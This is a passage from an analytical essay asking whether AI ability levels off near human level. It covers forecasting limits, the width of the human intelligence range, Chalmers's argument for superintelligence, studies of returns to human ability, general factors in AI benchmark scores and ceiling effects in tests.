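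People also cannot tell from their own results how close they are to the floor. A forecaster's total error combines unavoidable error with error she could have avoided, and her record shows only the total. If she is wrong 30% of the time, the floor could be 29% or 10%. If a rival does better with the same information, the floor must be lower than she thought. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander writes that in 2010 people would probably have put the limit near the level of professional superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. The team Samotsvety has since consistently beaten ordinary superforecasters.

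The best reply is that very different methods sometimes have nearly the same error. Daniel Reeves, whose case Astral Codex Ten discusses, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. To support their claim of irreducible error, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, in which many research teams used the same survey data to predict how people's lives would turn out, and even the best did poorly. When sophisticated methods barely beat crude ones, the remaining error may well be unavoidable. But methods that use the same data can all miss the same thing, and Salganik's study tested what could be predicted from one dataset, not how close human experts come to the limit of prediction in politics.

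Alexander also thinks sport is a misleading guide, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because superforecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from geopolitical questions as the sports figures suggest is possible. He says AI is already close to the best people, and he puts the odds that it will go far beyond them at about 70 to 30.

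Even so, his rough estimates of the gain are modest. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, he thinks the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. Even a four-point improvement would be meaningful to a trader who made thousands of such bets, though Kapoor and Narayanan might not call it that.

### How AI could still change a great deal

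Smith expects large gains even without much smarter machines, partly because firms can run more copies and build more robots, whereas nobody knows how to raise birth rates by much. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. One reader objects that firms stop adding capital once the returns fall far enough, and that AI hardware loses value quickly. Smith agrees that there is an equilibrium, but expects each person to have far more machines at that point than now, just as a modern worker has far more than a premodern worker who had a few tools and farm animals.

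He also expects AI to spread tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people use but can't fully explain. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. Smith says no one, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths have built up similar tricks over four decades. If a rival fitted its plant with sensors and its workers with smart glasses, AI could look for small improvements, have the workers try them and learn from the results. The trials would also produce new facts, which Sosin says reasoning can't do. A reader doubts that recordings from the sensors and glasses would be enough, since they capture what workers do but not why.

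Smith's remaining reason is the "cloud laws" of the last section, patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp. He wonders whether plasma, turbulence and even economies follow such laws rather than being chaotic. Unlike his other two reasons, this one conflicts with the claim that people are near the floor. A pattern too complicated for people to see looks like chance to them, so some of the error that Kapoor and Narayanan call irreducible could be a regularity that a machine would learn. The first system to learn it would have an advantage that no number of copies of a weaker system could match, at least until someone else's system learned it too.

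## The argument that human ability is no natural limit

People who expect AI to go far beyond human ability usually accept that its ability has some limit. Physics limits every computer, and no forecaster can predict the tosses of a fair coin better than chance. But they see no reason for the limit to be close to human ability.

### A narrow human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, thinks people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare themselves with each other. In his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he wrote that we tend to put the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, the two would be at almost the same point, because all healthy people have brains of the same design. Nick Bostrom made the same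 comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If they are right, an AI that improves steadily could seem stupid for years and then pass both the village idiot and Einstein in a short time.

Bostrom also thinks that people are probably the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, which is some 500 generations. If civilisation requires a minimum level of intelligence, the first species to reach that level will start building one before evolution has had time to make it much more intelligent. Its intelligence at that point will therefore be close to the minimum, however high the maximum may be.

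Chess fits Yudkowsky's picture badly. The program Mac Hack won a tournament game against an amateur in 1967, but Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until thirty years later. The human range in chess was wide when measured in years of engineering. Yudkowsky could reply that differences in chess skill come far more from years of study than from differences in players' brains. But there is no agreed unit for measuring how wide the human range is on a scale that includes mice and machines. And even if Einstein is very close to the village idiot on that scale, we still don't know how far it continues above Einstein.

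### Whether the best people bunch together

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander makes a related argument against Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that trained people are already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. He agrees that some error is irreducible, but denies that there is any such thing as "the human level". The most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and better tools and methods keep raising the record. He compares treating the current champion as the limit to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. He concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example and may not have much room left for improvement.

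A reader objected in the comments at AI Futures Project that a series of broken records can still approach a limit, as when each generation of runners takes fewer seconds off the record than the last. Someone replied that this could be tested, because if people were near a limit on intelligence itself, the best of them would bunch together just below it. The reader answered that they do seem to bunch together, since Aristotle and later geniuses all seem to be at roughly the same level, even though Aristotle lived in a world of about 50 million people and later geniuses had billions of contemporaries.

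This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because geniuses of different eras would look much alike even if intelligence followed a bell curve with no upper limit. On such a curve, a person who is one in 100 is about 2.3 standard deviations above average (a standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, equal to 15 points on an IQ test). One in a million is 4.8, one in 50 million is 5.5 and one in 8 billion is 6.3. The best member of a population 160 times as large as Aristotle's would therefore be less than one standard deviation above the best member of his.

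The same calculation fits poorly with Alexander's description of human talent as long-tailed, meaning that the very best are far ahead of the merely excellent. On a bell curve, the gains from a larger population keep shrinking. IQ scores can't show which description is right, because psychologists scale them to fit a bell curve.

Another commenter pointed out that a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. If geniuses do reach similar levels of ability, the cause may be a limit on the size of human brains, which would not apply to a machine.

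### What held the brain back

The brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses around a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. Ancestors with larger brains had to find more food, and their births were more dangerous for their mothers. Brains are also slow. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 120 metres per second. At that speed a signal takes more than a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain, so the parts of a much larger brain would be harder to coordinate.

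A data centre has none of these problems. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres in the time a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. That doesn't make the data centre more intelligent than a person. Computer chips may need far more energy than neurons to do the same work, and a larger brain isn't always more intelligent, since an elephant's weighs about three times as much as ours. But if food, birth and slow signals stopped the human brain from growing, engineers have no reason to stop at the same point.

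Like Towell, Alexander argues that evolution didn't fit people to many of the tasks we now care about, such as getting the best possible Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. He also mentions disputed evidence that people evolved greater intelligence in the last 10,000 years in response to farming. If they did, their ancestors can't have been at the maximum.

The best argument for a natural limit near human level comes from evolution. Intelligence gave one species control of the planet, so we would expect evolution to keep increasing it for as long as more was worth having. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years and then stopped growing. Perhaps they stopped because extra intelligence no longer brought much benefit, in which case it might not bring a machine much benefit either.

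But evolution stops enlarging the brain when further growth would do more harm than good, and this can happen while a larger brain would still bring large benefits. Suppose that a brain of size *n* brings a benefit of 5 × ln(*n*) and that each unit of size subtracts 1 from this benefit. One more unit then adds about 5/*n*, which is more than 1 only while *n* is below 5, so the brain stops growing at 5. Now suppose that in another species the benefit is 25 × (1 − 1/*n*). One more unit adds about 25/*n*², so growth again stops at 5.

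If engineers could build both kinds of mind at a thousandth of the cost, the best size for the first would rise to 5,000, and its benefit would rise from about 8 to about 43. The best size for the second would rise to 158, but its benefit would rise only from 20 to 24.8 and could never exceed 25. Both species had falling returns and brains that stopped at the same size, yet cheaper hardware helps the first far more than the second. We therefore can't tell which of the two we resemble from the fact that human brains stopped growing.

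Evolution may also have stopped increasing human intelligence too early, or may not have finished. A clever individual has to feed its own brain, but the whole group can copy its inventions, so individuals may evolve less intelligence than would be best for the species. Language probably made intelligence much more valuable, and by common estimates it is only 50,000 to 150,000 years old. New mutations also appear faster than natural selection can remove them, and on average they do more harm than good. If many of them slightly reduce intelligence, even the most intelligent people carry some, and a person without any would be more intelligent than anyone who has lived.

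### From human-level AI to something greater

AI progress might slow near human level because people make AI, even if evolution set no limit there. Language models learn from text that people wrote, people judge many of their answers, and human research has produced most of the improvements so far. If Martians twice as able as humans built an AI from Martian books, their progress might slow near the Martian level for the same reasons, and they might mistake the slowdown for a law of nature.

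The philosopher David Chalmers has set out an argument that helps to show how serious this problem is. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
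2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. The existence of AI++ would therefore contradict Deutsch's view that machines can be faster than people but can't think in ways that people can't.

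Chalmers defends the second premise by arguing that people will build AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. In one of his talks, The New Atlantis reported, he excluded biological reproduction and brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. Parents can produce human-level intelligence but have no way to increase it, and a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. The worry about human makers is that training on human text might be more like copying than an extendible method.

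Yudkowsky answered this worry in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by arguing that training rewards a model for better predictions even after it has passed the ability of the people who wrote the text. One of his examples is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote the page only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the page word by word gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to manage this for large primes.

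A model can also outperform the people it learns from by combining their answers. If three people each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Besides human text, developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and AI systems have surpassed the best people at some such tasks. Human ability is a more serious limit in work like running a company, where good results take years to appear and people have to judge the quality of a decision in the meantime.

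The third premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and so on. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the improvements could keep shrinking. If the first new machine improves on its designer by 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches 20.

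In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions rule this out, because they require each generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers McDermott's formal point but makes the premise harder to accept, since anyone who believes in a ceiling will deny that every generation can produce a successor that much better. Falling returns to research effort could also prevent improvements of that size.

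Chalmers's second premise is easier to defend because, as he notes, it requires only a small, finite improvement on human-level AI. Someone who believes in a ceiling can accept this premise, since an AI slightly more intelligent than Einstein is consistent with the claim that intelligence levels off "not far above" people, and only AI++ would refute that claim.

A slowdown caused by human makers could still make AI systems interchangeable for a while, much as Rao thinks shared public text does. But a developer who found a way past the obstacle could pull far ahead, which would be impossible at a natural limit.

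### Whether more ability keeps paying among people

Research on people can show whether returns to intelligence level off within the human range. Psychologists and sociologists have measured the ability of large groups of young people and checked decades later what became of them.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, founded in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that four of the groups took the SAT at about age 12 or 13, although this American test is meant for students about to leave high school. Many of them would have scored near full marks on a test for their own age, which is called a ceiling effect. The harder test separated children who were all in about the top 1%.

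More than twenty years later, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters of that 1%. Those in the top quarter were more likely to have earned a doctorate, published scientific research or obtained a patent, although the bottom quarter was exceptionally able too. A review, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, finds no sign of a threshold above which more aptitude stops mattering for a wide range of life outcomes. It also reports that gifted students earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the general rate. The comparison between quarters matters more, because a comparison with the general population can't reveal a plateau within the top 1%.

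Doctorates are also an imperfect measure, because the share of a group who earn them can't exceed 100%. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a finding that students from talent searches earned PhDs at 50 times the general rate. If about 1% of the population earns a PhD, that is half of the group, and even a far more able group could not exceed 100 times the general rate. Universities also choose students partly by tests like the SAT, so a higher score helps people get into a doctoral programme whether or not they are better at research. Patents don't have either problem to the same extent.

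Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the popular belief that more intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four studies that had followed representative samples totalling 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and looked at education, work, health and social life. For each outcome, they checked whether a line with a bend fitted the data better than a straight one. According to a summary of the results, the bends they found explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people and did not reappear from one sample to the next.

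This is good evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 100 or 120, but much weaker evidence against one near the top of the range. In a representative sample of that size, only about 1,100 people would have an IQ above 130, and about 65 would have one above 145. Even a sharp bend at 145 would hardly change how well the line fits, because so few people are above it. The study of precocious youth fills part of this gap, since it recruited mainly from the top of the range.

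The shape of the relationship can also depend on the outcome. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* found that adults of average childhood ability had the most debt, while those at both extremes had the least. For financial stress, a straight line fitted best.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to contradict the other studies. The researchers compared the cognitive ability of 59,387 Swedish-born men (Fortune, 2023) with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The men had taken the army's compulsory test of cognitive ability at 18 or 19, in the years 1971 to 1977 and 1980 to 1999 (Big Think). Men who earned more had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and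 the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. Differences in prestige between doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament had no relation to their ability (Linköping University, 2023).

Keuschnigg and his co-authors think that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does. Their study covered only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged. A bigger problem with treating it as evidence of falling returns to intelligence is that it measured how able people are at each level of pay, not how much people achieve at each level of ability. Average ability can level off at high pay even when returns to intelligence do not fall.

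Imagine 10,000 people. Of the 9,000 with ordinary ability, 900 become well paid and 90 extremely well paid. Of the 1,000 with high ability, 500 become well paid and 50 extremely well paid. High-ability people make up 36% of both the well paid and the extremely well paid, so ability has plateaued among top earners. Yet a person of high ability is five times as likely as someone of ordinary ability to reach either group.

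The Swedish result also did not appear in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary draft, Terviö (2023) ran the same comparison on Finnish conscripts, with complete records for about 336,000 men. The two countries look remarkably similar across the lower 90% of earners, but the Finnish curve becomes steeper at the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile on the cognitive test, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and those in the top 1% averaged the 80th. The true curve may be even steeper, because Finland's statistics had replaced the very highest wages with a typical top wage, which would tend to flatten it.

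Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. Rich Swedes and Finns may differ in how they turn earnings into capital income, which the data leave out. The Swedes also took the test before military service began, and future top earners may have tried less hard on it, but this effect would have to be large and confined to the top to explain the difference.

Terviö also examined the reverse, how much men earned at each level of ability. Earnings rose across the whole range, again more steeply near the top. He cites a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score for visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. For invention, then, the returns to ability show no sign of levelling off within the range the test can measure.

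This research covers only people, so it can't locate a ceiling above the most able of them. Pay is a particularly poor guide to what a more able mind could achieve, because it depends partly on having an advantage over other people. Even the steady gains in doctorates and patents are hard to project beyond the human range. If Yudkowsky is right that the human range is a tiny part of the scale, these studies cover only a short stretch of the curve, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, including one that is about to level off.

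## The argument that no single measure fits different systems

Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence has mice near one end and Einstein further along, and some people place a ceiling a little beyond Einstein. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the scale. They think AI systems and people have such different strengths and weaknesses that nobody can rank them on one line without making arbitrary choices. If so, asking whether general intelligence levels off near human level is a badly posed question, because there is no single quantity that could level off.

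### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are many of both, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One person can choose some tasks, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, while another can choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number.

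The choice of weights matters because a system can be good at one task and bad at another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of savants, some of whom can name the day of the week for any date across several centuries despite a serious cognitive disability. They expect AI to have even less familiar combinations of abilities, because its architecture differs from a brain's and evolution did not shape it. They call this "strange intelligence".

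Their main example is software that recognises images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the software labels it as something else entirely. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

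The same reasoning applies to success. We may be able to infer something about a person's wider abilities from a high IQ score, but only because the two are correlated in people. A language model with the same score may lack those abilities.

This is a serious objection to the version of the ceiling argument in which ability itself levels off. It weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument much less, because their predictions concern particular fields. We can test whether a machine forecasts elections better than trained people without a general scale of intelligence.

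### The comparison with size

The parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume and nobody has agreed on a measure. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to answer arguments like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. Because intelligence has many dimensions, it may be hard to name the day when AI overtakes people, but a growing child still becomes smarter than a chimpanzee even though that day is equally hard to name.

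A cargo ship is taller and heavier than a person and has more volume, so it is larger however we combine the three measures. Whether a hot-air balloon is larger than a lorry depends on how we combine them, because the balloon has more volume and the lorry weighs more. An AI that was better than people at everything would be like the ship. The argument for interchangeable AI is about the leading AI systems, which are more like the balloon and the lorry when we compare them with each other.

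Size also has units, such as metres and kilograms. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, and that equal steps on the ECI needn't be equal steps in ability. Without a unit, we can rank systems but can't say that progress is slowing, since the length of the tasks a system can handle may grow tenfold while its score barely rises.

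Specific weaknesses may not last. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, but a reader replied that OpenAI's o3, a newer model, got it right. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran still expects even very capable systems to do some things that look incredibly dumb. He thinks they will learn to avoid most of their weak points, much as people avoid one of theirs by turning on the light in a dark room, but will run into some of them when they attempt something really big.

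### A local unit of intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in 2023, proposing that intelligence has local units, as wealth does. Dollars are a poor way to compare wealth across distant countries or centuries, but within one place and time, people with more dollars are generally richer. For language models with the same general architecture, trained by the best current methods, Barak chose the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training. He didn't claim that this unit could rank people, elephants and GPT-4.

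At the time, developers spent more than 99.9% of that computation on pretraining. Barak thought that pretraining supplied nearly all of a model's intelligence and that the remaining training mostly made the model useful. In his view, many different AI agents could therefore draw on the same source of intelligence.

Data on freely available models give his idea some support. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the main factor behind them looked like a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in a model. Developers usually increase this number along with training computation.

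Reasoning models have since made the unit much less reliable. Developers train them with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base as its ordinary model V3. V3 solved about 39% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and R1 solved about 80%. By DeepSeek's figures, the reinforcement learning cost only about 5% as much as training the base. The same amount of extra pretraining would almost certainly have improved the model's mathematics far less, but it might have improved its knowledge of obscure facts more.

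Reinforcement learning soon came to use a lot of computation too. In 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much computation on it for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Reasoning models also do better when they use more computation on each answer, so one trained model can have several levels of ability. In terms of Barak's comparison, pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering are now three currencies with no fixed exchange rate. This doesn't refute his claim, which he limited to the methods of 2023, but it shows how quickly a measure tied to particular methods can go out of date.

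### How to extract a general factor

Barak measured what goes into a model. Researchers have also applied methods from psychology, which start from test scores. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale every column to the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If all the tests correlate positively, every weight in this sum is positive, and researchers can treat the component as a general factor. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.

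If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains this share of the variance (the differences between models):

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

With five tests, a correlation of 0.9 gives 92%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60%, and no correlation still gives 20%. The percentage therefore means little unless we know how many tests there were.

Small samples further inflate the share of variance that the first component explains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, repeatedly shuffled the scores of 19 models on five tests, which destroys any real relationship between the tests. In 5% of the shuffles, the first component still explained more than 41% of the variance.

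Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which counts only the variation that tests share (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

### What studies of language models find

A single factor usually explains most of the variance in AI models' scores across different tests. In Krakauer's study of 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek R1, the first component explained 90% of the variance in their real scores on five tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and got 75%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, got about 66% from 591 models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95%, but from only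 ten models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. In people, the general factor of intelligence, *g*, typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores.

These figures are high partly because models improve over time. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a table covering several years of models will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, his general factor still explained 77%, so models released around the same time also differ in something general.

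Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer to complete a job, but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so this component seems to reflect what each company chose to work on.

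Other studies interpret the second component differently or find no clear meaning for it. Krakauer's second component separates school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and advanced science, but it failed his significance test. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that only five components explain about 97% of the variance across 32 benchmarks, but could not match them to clear-cut topics.

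Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides a trade-off, with strength in one kind of task coming at the expense of others. After he removed that factor, the correlations between what remained of the scores averaged −0.24. But removing the factor automatically produces negative correlations. His five tests had almost equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, so his figure is about what we would expect if there were no trade-off.

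The number of factors also depends on the tests, because a factor can only reflect abilities that the tests measure. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow.

### From similar systems to different ones

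Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may improve a model at everything, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

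On either explanation, the factor may apply only to systems that succeed for the same reasons. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase as children grow up, but the correlation largely disappears among adults. Language models have similar architectures, training texts and training methods, which could make their abilities rise together. We can't assume that the same abilities would rise together in a brain or a new kind of AI.

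The ECI uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to fit each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. In late August 2026, researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add nine groups of people to that scale, from average adults to committees of experts. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains that most people do almost perfectly on the ARC puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index cannot rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

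A version with four scales was much better than a single scale at predicting scores the researchers had held back. Models were already ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on abstract puzzles. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently. The result is good evidence that a single scale doesn't fit both people and AI, but weak evidence that four is the right number.

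Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models can fail the same test for different reasons. In one test, 11 people searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to remember where they had already looked. They scored 0.90 out of 1, which rose to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so memory had limited their scores. Ten AI models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with images. Across all the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions that people did worse on. For the other eight models, a task's difficulty for people did not predict its difficulty for AI, though the human sample is small and the models date from 2025.

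### Whether the general factor weakens near the top

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed *g* in 1904, later suspected that it matters less among more able people. In 1927 he reported that correlations between tests averaged about 0.78 among children with intellectual disabilities and about 0.47 among other children. He called this the law of diminishing returns because he thought that the more general ability people have, the less additional ability improves their performance. Even if he was right, people's specific abilities could keep rising, so the law does not imply a ceiling on performance.

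Psychologists still disagree about Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Murray, Dixon and Johnson showed in 2013 that the pattern can appear as a statistical artefact when a test is too easy or too hard for some of the people who take it. A 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling supported the law. The pattern is common in human data, but its cause is uncertain.

A similar pattern appears in Krakauer's data. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the general factor explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven models from the following six months, it explained 77%. It explained 64% among four later models tested on slightly fewer benchmarks, but four models are too few for a firm conclusion. Krakauer thinks the companies had begun to specialise. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two groups, so a ceiling effect could also have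 weakened the correlations.

The factor can also weaken simply because the models are closer together in general ability. Suppose that across all models, the general part of a score has nine times the variance of the part specific to the test, so any two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two parts have equal variance among the leading models, the correlation there is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. By the earlier formula, the general factor's share on five tests falls from 92% to 60%, even though the tests depend on general ability as much as before. If all the models had the same general ability, the correlation would be zero and the share would be 20%.

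We would therefore expect a weaker general factor among the best models if they were converging on a ceiling, but also if their developers were specialising. To tell which was happening, researchers would have to check whether differences in general ability were shrinking or differences in specific abilities were growing. They would also need tests that are still hard for the best models, and far more than seven models of similar date. Nobody has yet shown that Spearman's law holds for AI.

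### Equal averages, opposite profiles

Suppose that system A completes 90% of legal tasks and 50% of programming tasks, while system B completes 50% of legal tasks and 90% of programming tasks. Both average 70%, so an index that weights the two subjects equally can't separate them. If a share *w* of a customer's work is legal, the systems complete

A: 50 + 40*w* per cent, and B: 90 − 40*w* per cent.

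The two are equal only when *w* is one half. For a law firm whose work is 90% legal, A completes 86% of the tasks and B completes 54%.

Even a customer with equal amounts of both kinds of work would get worse results by treating the systems as interchangeable. If a project requires one legal task and one programming task to both succeed, and failures are independent, either system alone completes it 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. Giving the legal task to A and the programming task to B raises the success rate to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

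Testing a single subject doesn't remove the problem. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard point out in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) that two systems with the same average may fail at different levels of difficulty. On a test with 70 easy problems and 30 hard ones, one system might solve all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while another solves 40 easy problems and all 30 hard ones. Both score 70%, but only the second would help a customer whose problems are all hard.

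Researchers who use AI to analyse text already face a choice of this kind. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from seven providers scored the same texts on various qualities. The first component explained 85% of the variation for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), but only 60% on average across all the qualities. A researcher measuring sentiment could probably switch to another provider's model and get similar results, but for most other qualities the choice of model could change the findings.

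## Do tests level off before systems do?

Step 4 of the argument for interchangeable AI is that general measures stop separating the best systems. Single tests regularly do this, often because of ceiling effects. Epoch AI finds that scores on AI benchmarks tend to level off within one to three years.

### An easy test and a hard one

Psychologists use item response theory to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of the test. In its simplest version, the chance of solving an item (a single question or task) is

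chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose two systems have abilities of 4 and 6. On items of difficulty 0 they score 98.2% and 99.8%, and on items of difficulty 5 they score 26.9% and 73.1%. Scores on the easy items have levelled off, but one system is still much more able than the other.

Luck makes the easy test even less useful. If it has 100 items, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two scores by about 1.4 points, nearly as much as the real gap of 1.6. We would need about 4,500 easy items to separate the systems as clearly as 100 hard ones do. A test can also be too hard to separate systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much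 more capable.

Errors in a test lower the highest score anyone can get by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the easy items, the two systems score about 88% and 90%. Their scores then stop rising well short of 100%, which could easily be mistaken for a limit of the models.

Test makers can recover some of the lost difference between scores by requiring reliability. If a system gets credit for an easy item only when it solves the item on all five attempts, and the attempts are independent, the two scores become 91.3% and 98.8%. AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports, includes a measure like this. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts.

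If people judge the results, their own ability limits what the test can measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from December 2026 that American adults could pick out images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so image generators could improve a great deal and the result would hardly change.

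### What happened to three benchmarks

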